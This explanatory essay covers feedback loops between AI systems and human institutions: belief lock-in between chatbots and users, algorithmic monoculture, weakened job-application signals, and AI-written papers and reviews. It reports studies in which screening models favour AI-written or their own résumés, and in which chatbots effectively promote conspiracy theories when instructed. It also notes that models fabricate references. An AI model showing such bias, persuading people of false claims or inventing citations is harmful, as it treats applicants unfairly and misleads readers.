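Filters that check only surface quality can miss even obvious nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that trap web crawlers in mazes of machine-generated pages. FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, contained one such page, which described something as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter gave the text a 98.5% confidence score for being English. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters, 3% of the archived maze pages passed. Fluent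 chatbot prose should be harder to catch, since it has fewer visible faults.

Filters that test whether a text is useful may work better. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations. They scored how consistently the models expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Randomly discarding 30% of the text did not prevent the decline. The score held up when they kept the 70% that did best on tests such as whether another model could find answers in the text or summarise it accurately. These tests reward clear text, though, so they might not protect text on rare topics.

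Licensing deals could help pay for new human writing. If a developer buys the right to use a newspaper's articles, the newspaper earns something even from readers who never visit its site, and the developer knows where the text came from. A payment for old articles leads to new writing only if the publisher spends some of it on new reporting. Licensing may do less for volunteer forums, because the money goes to the site's owner and the volunteers may care more about having readers or a good reputation.

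## Can the loop lock in beliefs?

People and a chatbot can seem to confirm each other's opinions when they are not independent, like web pages that copy one another's mistakes. The chatbot learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them. They take the answer as independent support and become more confident, and the next version of the chatbot learns from these more confident users.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence will do little to change. Lock-in can happen without AI, as in their examples of the belief that the sun circles the earth and the acceptance of slavery. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

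### How users count the same evidence twice

In the model, a group of users and one chatbot estimate the same quantity, such as the average delay on a train line. In every round, each user makes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains a random error. The user keeps a private average of these measurements and mixes it with the chatbot's latest answer to form a combined belief. The chatbot forms its answer from all the users' combined beliefs.

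When beliefs are combined, those that seem to rest on more evidence get more weight. This is correct for independent sources, but the chatbot and its users are not independent. Suppose a user has made ten measurements, and the chatbot learns the result and repeats it to the user. If the user treats the answer as ten new measurements, the user becomes as confident as someone with twenty. The chatbot then learns from a user who seems to have made twenty measurements, and the count keeps rising.

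Qiu and colleagues think users and developers both make this mistake in practice. Users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party and forget that it learns from people like them. Developers treat users' preferences as an independent source of truth, although earlier versions of the chatbot may have influenced them. To avoid the mistake, a person or model has to know where a piece of evidence came from. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to track this.

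### The threshold for lock-in

Whether the double counting gets out of hand depends on how much users and chatbot trust each other. Trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as just as reliable as one's own. Trust of 0.1 means counting ten reported measurements as one. Qiu and colleagues put all the trust levels into a "trust matrix", in which each row lists how much one participant trusts each of the others. With a chatbot and two users, it looks like this:

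| | in the chatbot | in user A | in user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's trust | 0 | λ1 | λ1 |
| User A's trust | λ2 | 0 | 0 |
| User B's trust | λ2 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ1 is the chatbot's trust in each user and λ2 is each user's trust in the chatbot. The users do not talk to each other, so their trust in each other is zero.

If there are N participants, N − 1 are users. When every user's confidence rises by one unit, the chatbot's rises by (N − 1)λ1, and this raises each user's confidence by a further (N − 1)λ1λ2. This last amount is the loop's gain, and the threshold for lock-in is a gain of 1. The general theorem covers any pattern of trust and uses the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which repeated evidence eventually grows at each step. In this example, the spectral radius is the square root of the gain, because a full turn of the loop takes two steps.

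With 100 users, one chatbot and trust of 0.10 each way, one unit of confidence from each user gives the chatbot 10 units. Each user counts a tenth of that, so exactly 1 unit comes back, a gain of 1. If trust is 0.11 each way, the gain is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21.

At that gain, double counting alone raises confidence by about 21% a turn, or almost 14,000-fold over 50 turns. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence, and the group settles on a false value. At a gain of 1 or less, the group approaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 15 numerical simulations at each of several gains. At 0.9 the runs converged towards the truth, at 1.0 they did so with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

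These results are about the combined belief, which the proof uses. The paper states the theorem with the symbol for the private average, but that must be a mistake, because an average of more and more independent measurements always approaches the truth.

A "false" belief here can also be nearly right, because any value that is not exactly right counts as false. In the example with trust of 0.11, the random errors of 100 users largely cancel out. If only the users take measurements, the equations imply that the final value will typically be off by about 2% of the error in a single measurement.

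Lock-in does more damage when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction, a case the model excludes by assumption. At a gain of 1.21, the first 20 rounds determine about 85% of the final belief. If every measurement in those rounds overstated the train delay by 10 minutes and later ones were accurate on average, the group's estimate would stay about 8.5 minutes too high, however long it kept measuring.

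### Could real trust be high enough?

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak, and for a large group it looks very easy to meet. With a million users, trust of only 0.001 each way gives a gain of 1. But they note that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows, so a poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

If this objection holds, the number of users doesn't affect whether beliefs lock in. Suppose the chatbot has a total trust of 1 to divide among its users. With 100 users, each gets 0.01, and the gain is 100 × 0.01 × λ2, or λ2. Lock-in then requires users to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. Some people may do so, especially on subjects they know little about, and participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments deferred more to answers labelled as AI. However, Qiu and colleagues do not estimate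 either kind of trust for a real chatbot.

A personal assistant that learns from only one user has the same problem on a smaller scale. The gain is λ1λ2, so lock-in requires at least one of the two to trust the other more than itself. In this model, personalisation would therefore make lock-in harder but still possible.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different model, in which the AI's training weights always add up to 1. Each person starts with one piece of private information, then repeatedly averages their neighbours' beliefs with the AI's output. Confidence cannot grow without limit, and beliefs always converge on a single value, but that value can be wrong because some groups have too much influence. For example, a majority twice the size of the minority should have two thirds of the influence. If people listen mostly to their own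 group, the majority can have up to 80% even without AI. An AI that gives the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the shared conclusion less accurate.

Retraining speed also matters. When the AI updates quickly, it keeps learning beliefs it has just influenced, and practically no choice of training weights reliably improves accuracy across different societies, though some choices do when it updates slowly. Using separate AI systems for separate topics, each trained on the people who know the topic, always improves accuracy in this model. However, no new evidence arrives after the start, so the model can show how a group reaches a distorted consensus but not whether later evidence could dislodge it.

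In Qiu and colleagues' model, evidence from outside the loop can prevent lock-in only if it changes how much the participants trust each other, because the gain depends only on trust. Training a chatbot on checkable answers, such as mathematical results or code that either runs or fails, may do this by making it rely less on users' opinions. If the chatbot's trust in each user falls from 0.11 to 0.05, the gain in the earlier example falls from 1.21 to 0.55. Moral and political questions rarely have answers that a computer can check, so this protection is weakest for the beliefs that worry Qiu and colleagues most.

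Users may also lose trust after catching the chatbot in a mistake. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in can survive slow changes in trust, as long as the gain stays above 1. If trust drops enough to push the gain below 1, their equations imply that the group can recover. Suppose confidence has built up over 50 turns at a gain of 1.21, and trust then drops to 0.07 each way. The gain falls to 0.49, and the excess confidence disappears in about 14 turns.

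### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions on a topic. The same model also played an "authority" that drew its views from those opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority.

The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. A larger model placed each agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

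On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents started in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all of them were close to 0.9.

The instructions may explain part of this. The researchers told the agents that the authority had expertise and told them to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages them from settling in the middle. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation shows convergence but doesn't test whether evidence could reverse it.

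Language models are also poor stand-ins for people in this kind of experiment. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an established study of opinion change with 12 language models and found that they generally conformed more than the human participants. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments, and concluded that such simulations are unreliable unless the agents start with realistic opinions. Qiu and colleagues did take the starting opinions from Reddit, but this does not remove the models' tendency to conform.

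The results may apply more directly to groups of AI agents. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that a consensus among LLM agents was far harder to remove than to establish. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) shows mathematically that if each exchange between two agents slightly raises their belief in a false claim, the whole population drifts towards confidence in it, whatever the agents believed at the start.

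### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users by analysing WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models. The conversations took place over about a year on a website that gave access to the models. They first removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use.

The researchers could not observe users' beliefs, so they measured the variety of concepts in users' messages. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main diversity score is higher when two concepts picked at random tend to be farther apart in the tree. Most of the tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

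Overall, diversity on these value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different kinds of work to different models, but they don't think this fully explains the difference.

They then tested whether diversity fell faster after OpenAI updated a model, since a new version may have learned from more recent human data. They used a regression kink design, which fits separate curves to the data before and after a date and tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. A gradual change, such as a slow shift in who visits the site, should not cause an abrupt change in slope. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could study. Results on other measures were mostly consistent with this for two of the updates but mixed for the third.

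The weakness of this method is that anything else that changes on the same date can also cause a bend. The update may change what people ask for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned from users. For instance, if a new version refuses more political questions, people may stop raising some political topics. The method can therefore link a fall in diversity to an update without showing that the feedback loop caused it. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

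They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, which helps rule out changes in who was using the site as the explanation. More updates were associated with lower diversity in all six combinations of diversity measure and data, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The six tests overlap heavily, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent tests would be.

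Even a clear fall in this kind of diversity would not show that beliefs had converged. A thousand people arguing about abortion from both sides would count as less diverse than a thousand people who each raise a different issue, even if the second group agreed about everything.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, using the same dataset but studying how people phrase their requests. It examined about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users and found that people settled into a few habitual phrasings within three to five sessions. When 246 of them switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. The study measured phrasing rather than beliefs, and switching to another model differs from receiving an update. Still, it suggests that users' messages can become less varied through habit, and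 change when the model changes, without the model having learned anything from them.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories show that chatbots can be quite good at changing minds, which is evidence against the idea that they mainly reinforce what people already think. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. In the second of two experiments, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something unrelated. Of the participants who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

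Most of the chatbot's effect came from evidence. In the first experiment, the standard chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points, while one that had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments reduced it by 3.8. Telling participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In pooled data from three experiments, the chatbot also substantially reduced belief among people with little trust in AI. A strongly held belief is therefore not necessarily locked in, even when it has survived years of public rebuttal.

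Chatbots can also help before much evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested them within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points more than in a control group. Longer-term effects were mixed. Two months after the attempt on Trump, participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church attack, although general conspiracy belief was about 3 points lower.

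However, chatbots can persuade people of false claims just as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. OpenAI's standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it became roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies. A later conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief.

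*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with chatbots made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on the chatbot, and that the changes lasted at least two weeks.

These experiments show that people will change their minds when a chatbot gives them contrary evidence, but not that a chatbot inside the loop would offer it. The researchers instructed the chatbots to disagree, and the models could draw on decades of articles and official reports that rebut well-known conspiracy theories. A belief is in more danger of lock-in if most users hold it and the training data mostly support it, because a chatbot trained on them may not challenge it.

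### Many decision makers, one system

Errors can also become entrenched when many organisations rely on the same system. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop variety and can lose the whole harvest to one disease.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants use the same algorithm, the average quality of their hires can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators. Suppose the algorithm overlooks a particular strong applicant 10% of the time, while a human evaluator does so 20% of the time. Two firms using separate evaluators who make independent mistakes will both overlook her 4% of the time, compared with 10% if both use the algorithm.

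This becomes a feedback loop if the firms retrain the algorithm on the careers of the people they hire. An applicant whom every firm rejects leaves no record that could prove the algorithm wrong, much like crime in a district that the police never patrol. If each firm used its own evaluator, one might hire her and find that she does well. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not model retraining, so this feedback loop is plausible but not one of their results.

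They stress that monoculture is not always harmful, and later work supports them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare there. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more similar rankings make matching more efficient, but that inequality may grow if rankings are more similar for some groups than others. There is less evidence from real systems. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues, which measured how often different systems reject the same people and supported the idea that sharing components makes this more common.

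Using chatbots from different companies may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces error variance by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only about 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77.

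Different chatbots may also influence opinions in similar ways. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,088 US participants, in which the choice of model made no significant difference to how people's views changed on any of 12 topics. The conversations shifted opinions in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. Similar influence is therefore not necessarily bad, but if the models share a mistake, a user who asks a second chatbot may only hear it again.

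Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice", which would require people to act on what these similar models tell them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The site's forecasts moved towards those of the language models, but mainly because both were closer to the truth. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it does not rule out some influence. Metaculus users were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy them.

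### Locked-in beliefs and locked-in customers

"Lock-in" can also mean dependence on a product. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people keep using partly because everyone has already learned it. A hospital may keep an AI system because its contract runs for another five years or because moving its records would cost too much. Its doctors may know all about the system's mistakes and want to replace it, in which case their beliefs are not locked in and they could switch if the cost were removed.

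Doctors who wrongly think their hospital's AI system is reliable would choose it again even if the hospital were free to switch. They need evidence of the system's mistakes, and they have to be willing to act on it. A long contract can make that evidence harder to get by giving them few chances to compare the system with another one.

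## How do institutions change when both sides use AI?

Employers and scientific publishers have to choose among the many applications and papers they receive. A good job application used to take hours to write, and a paper took months. That effort limited how many arrived, and readers could infer something about the writer from it. AI removes much of the effort, and the people reading applications and papers now use AI too.

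### What a cover letter used to show

Economists call an action a signal if the time, effort or money it requires reveals something about the person who takes it. A letter that responds to the details of a job advert takes time, and strong candidates generally have more reason to spend that time than weak ones. An employer can therefore learn something from the letter even if the job involves no writing.

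*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied how much employers valued tailored proposals on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short coding jobs with a price and a written proposal. The researchers used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before chatbots were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

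To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before chatbots, then simulated it with written proposals that carried no information at all. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The 19% fall is simulated, although at least one later paper cites it as observed.

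Workers lost about 4% of their gains from the simulated market, while employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. If that is right, employers have little financial reason to repair the signal.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened on the same site after April 2023, when it gave members on its higher-priced plans a button that writes a tailored proposal. The correlation between tailoring and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for proposals written without the button, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

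Total hiring and wages did not detectably change over the following five months. This outcome is milder than the simulated one, although total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs.

As employers shift from writing to track record as evidence of ability, newcomers are likely to be at a disadvantage because they have no record to show. Reputation is also a weak replacement for writing. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

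*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that on Upwork, a similar site, workers' skills and experience mattered less for predicting demand after ChatGPT's release, and price mattered more, in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Weaker signals could explain this, but so could AI making workers more interchangeable at the job itself.

### More applications for the same jobs

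Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby cited in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). A weak job market can also raise this number, so AI is probably not the only cause.

If the number of jobs is fixed, applicants can push each other into sending more applications. When everyone else sends 10% more, each application is about 9% less likely to succeed, so a person has to send 10% more to keep the same chance of a job. If everyone responds this way, the loop's gain is 1 and the increase never fades. The time needed to write an application used to stop many people from keeping up, which kept the gain below 1.

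Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, says jobseekers and employers are caught in an "AI doom loop". *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (Royle, 2026) reports his description of the loop, in which jobseekers pay about $20 for a tool that applies to large numbers of jobs, employers use AI to filter the applications, and people who hear nothing back apply to even more jobs. Greenhouse sells products meant to fix this problem, so Chait has an interest in describing it vividly.

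Employers can also flood the job market with posts written with AI. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) describes an experiment in which an online job site offered a random half of about 182,000 new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers were 20% more likely to publish a post, and each post drew 5% more applications, but the group made no more hires than the other half. Its posts attracted 106,565 extra applications, so jobseekers spent a lot of time on applications that produced no additional hires.

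Wiles and Horton think that writing a job post used to show that an employer was serious about hiring. The AI drafts brought in employers who cared less about hiring, and they made the posts more generic, so applicants found it harder to spot the jobs that suited them. In a later version, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), they estimate that jobseekers lost six times as much per post as employers saved in writing time.

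Writing help can still benefit the person who uses it. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, in which help with résumé writing raised the chance of getting hired by 8%. The tool improved people's own writing and did not generate whole documents.

SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) summarises experiments by economists at Tilburg University in which recruiters from large Dutch companies judged applicants' cover letters. ChatGPT improved the letters but did not raise the applicants' chances, because it mostly polished generic passages, while recruiters cared about personal motivation and clarity.

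### Do screening models favour AI-written text?

Employers who use a language model to screen applications may add another distortion if the model favours résumés it wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread. Each model then compared its versions with the originals. After controls for content quality, the major models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own versions.

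Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or letting several models vote, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

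A comparison with human writing cannot show whether a model favours its own text in particular or AI-written text in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over those of Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own.

#### Own text or a shared taste?

Outside hiring, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, asked language models to choose between products from two descriptions, one written by a person and one by an AI system. Most of the models chose the product with GPT-4's description at least 79% of the time. Research assistants who saw the same kind of pairs preferred GPT-4's description 28% of the time. The models seemed to respond to something in the writing that people did not see as a sign of a better product.

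A later version of the experiment used the same five models as both writers and choosers, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations. If, for example, all five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 90% of the time, GPT-4's choices would reflect a shared taste rather than favouritism towards its own text. A model shows favouritism only if it chooses its own text more often than predicted from how often models in general choose that writer's text and how often the chooser picks AI text in general.

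In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the experiment this way, using 21,828 choices among products, paper abstracts and film summaries. The average extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. An extra preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

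Żatuchin notes that the answer matters to the company he runs, which measures how AI systems describe brands. The reanalysis also covers only models released by 2024. In another published experiment that he reanalysed, models did favour their own text, by about 15 points. But that text answered factual questions, so a model could have preferred its own because it agreed with the answer. He also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

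The evidence that screening models prefer the same style is stronger than the evidence that models generally favour their own text, although particular models may do so. If the models prefer the same style, any applicant can satisfy most of them by writing in it, and applications will become more alike. But if each model favours its own text, applicants gain by finding out or guessing which model the employer uses.

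#### A test with 11 writers and 9 screeners

The largest test in hiring is *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The researchers picked 50 real CVs for each of ten real job adverts. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of them also screened the candidates, scoring them from 1 to 10. Including repeats, there were 414,000 evaluations. All the applicants had AI help, so the test measures whether it matters which model they used.

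Which model wrote the letter mattered most when the screeners saw only the letter. The most popular writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored an average of 0.45 points above the norm for the same candidates. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points. They agreed much less about which model had written the best letter, although they still agreed strongly about the candidates. The CV evidently supplied most of the information they used.

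Screeners differed in ways the average doesn't show. On a ranking-based measure, most became less sensitive to the choice of writer once they saw the CV, but DeepSeek V3.2 became considerably more sensitive.

Pagan and colleagues tested whether these small differences could change a shortlist. They ranked the 50 candidates by CV alone and called the top 25 strong, then gave the strong candidates letters from one model and the weaker ones letters from another. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates had letters from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. This pairing pushed about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates off the shortlist.

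That figure is in addition to the roughly two candidates the screeners displaced even when everyone used the same writer. For some individual screeners and pairings, the mismatch took away about 3.2 places. Wrongly rejected candidates never reach the interview, where a wrong shortlisting might be corrected, and they don't learn why they were rejected.

Some of the results are consistent with the screeners sharing a taste. They largely agreed on which letters they liked, and measurable features such as readability and closeness to the job advert explained almost all of the differences. Some models also showed self-preference once the CV was visible. It was highest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

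Pagan and colleagues worry that people who cannot pay will have to use the small laptop models, which came last. But many people can use a commercial chatbot for free, so this may affect fewer applicants than the worst pairing suggests. The researchers also matched the candidates to jobs, whereas real applicants choose jobs they think they could get.

### How employers and applicants respond

Job applicants already write with automated filters in mind. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, an article on a company survey, reports that nearly half of the candidates who use AI do so to get past automated screening. Some applicants also add skills they don't have or hide text in their résumés, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026).

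Some recruiters have become suspicious of the polish they once looked for. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025. One said, "There's no such thing as a perfect candidate," and now looks harder at anyone who seems to be one. Another treats bold type in a résumé as a warning sign. Several said they had gone back to relying on gut instinct and cultural fit. The researchers point out that such judgements can bring back the personal biases that AI screening was supposed to reduce.

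People who wrote their own applications can lose out too. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI. The figure counts recruiters, so it does not show how often this happens to candidates.

An AI filter can strengthen the feedback loop even if it saves the employer time, because it lets the company handle more applications without discouraging people from sending them. If the filter mostly rewards applications that closely match the job advert, it also gives applicants a reason to have a chatbot copy the advert's wording.

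Rules that require applicants to give something up for each application are more likely to damp the loop. Greenhouse lets jobseekers mark one job a month, across all the companies that use its software, as their "dream job". Chait says these candidates get hired about five times as often as others. Much of that difference could be because people pick jobs that suit them, but their choice is also useful information for the employer. The flag works as a signal because jobseekers get only one a month and can't use a chatbot to get more.

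Greenhouse has also bought a company whose AI can interview every applicant, so that applying in bulk would take people time again. This may drive away good candidates as well as mass applicants. According to Axios, 38% of US applicants said they had abandoned a job application because it involved an AI interview. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching. Such withdrawals are negative feedback on the number of applications, but they help employers only if the people who leave are less suitable.

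Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that job sites also charge employers ten cents or a dollar for an AI-written post, to deter those with no real interest in hiring.

Employers can also add human interviews. More than half of the employers in a recent Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers had done so, according to Employment Practices Solutions. Interviews make written polish less important, but they slow hiring down, and employers still have to decide whom to interview.

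Qian and Yu (2026) analyse that decision mathematically in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*. In their model, as applicants differ more in their ability to polish an application, the best hiring rule for society comes closer to using qualifications and work history alone. To protect people with weaker records, they propose that employers admit applicants with the strongest records directly and let some of the others compete through written or similar evidence. Newcomers would then keep some of the chance they lose when employers rely only on reputation.

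The hiring evidence covers most links in the loop, but from different sources. Evidence that applications have become a weaker signal comes from freelance sites, evidence of bias towards AI text from experiments, and evidence of changes in recruiters' habits from interviews and company surveys. None of these studies followed the same employers and applicants through successive rounds of hiring, so the full "doom loop" is a well-supported suspicion that has not yet been shown.

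### AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

Scientists also write for readers who have too much to read and may use AI to get through it. Language models often make up references, so the number of invented references gives a rough idea of how fast careless AI use is growing. A *Lancet* study of 2.5 million biomedical papers, reported by ChatAI, found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Another study, cited in *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints from 2025. These counts miss authors who use AI and check the result, so the share of papers written with AI must be much higher.

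Reviewers use AI too. The AI-written ICLR reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues identified were more generous than human ones, but their comparison does not show whether AI reviewers are especially generous to AI-written papers.

Laurito and colleagues came closer to testing this in the part of their original experiment that used paper abstracts. Language models chose which of two papers to include in a literature review, one with its authors' own abstract and one with an abstract by GPT-4. Seven of the eight models chose the paper with GPT-4's abstract 70% to 82% of the time. Human assistants preferred GPT-4's abstract in 60% of cases, or 65% excluding those where they had no preference.

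The gap between models and people is much smaller for abstracts than for products, and Laurito and colleagues call the result inconclusive because GPT-4 may simply write better abstracts. Choosing a paper for a literature review is also easier than judging its methods. If AI reviewers reward AI-written text, authors will have a reason to use more of it, and the growing number of papers will give reviewers more reason to use AI.

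### arXiv's cap on submissions

The flood of papers has already led arXiv to change its rules. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields use the website to post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, more than one for every five submissions.

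arXiv first tightened its rules on content. In autumn 2025, it began to require outside peer review for computer science review articles and position papers, which moderators had previously accepted at their discretion, as The Decoder reported. This relieves the moderators by passing work to journals and conferences, whose reviewers may themselves be using AI. Authors also risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). That penalty falls on carelessness, and authors can avoid it by checking their references without writing any fewer papers.

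On 1 October 2026, arXiv went further and limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who went far beyond it. The cap replaces that practical limit with a formal rule. arXiv calls it a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

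Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. Growth had averaged just under 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth or had no effect, but one month of data is too little to tell, especially as submissions can vary with the academic calendar.

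A cap on submissions per person can easily fail to reduce the total. Suppose that 9,000 people submit one paper a month, 500 submit two and 500 submit four, for a total of 12,000. A limit of two a month removes 1,000 papers. If the number of people who submit then grows by 10%, the total is back above 12,000. The day after the announcement, the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that co-authors can also take turns submitting, because the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper.

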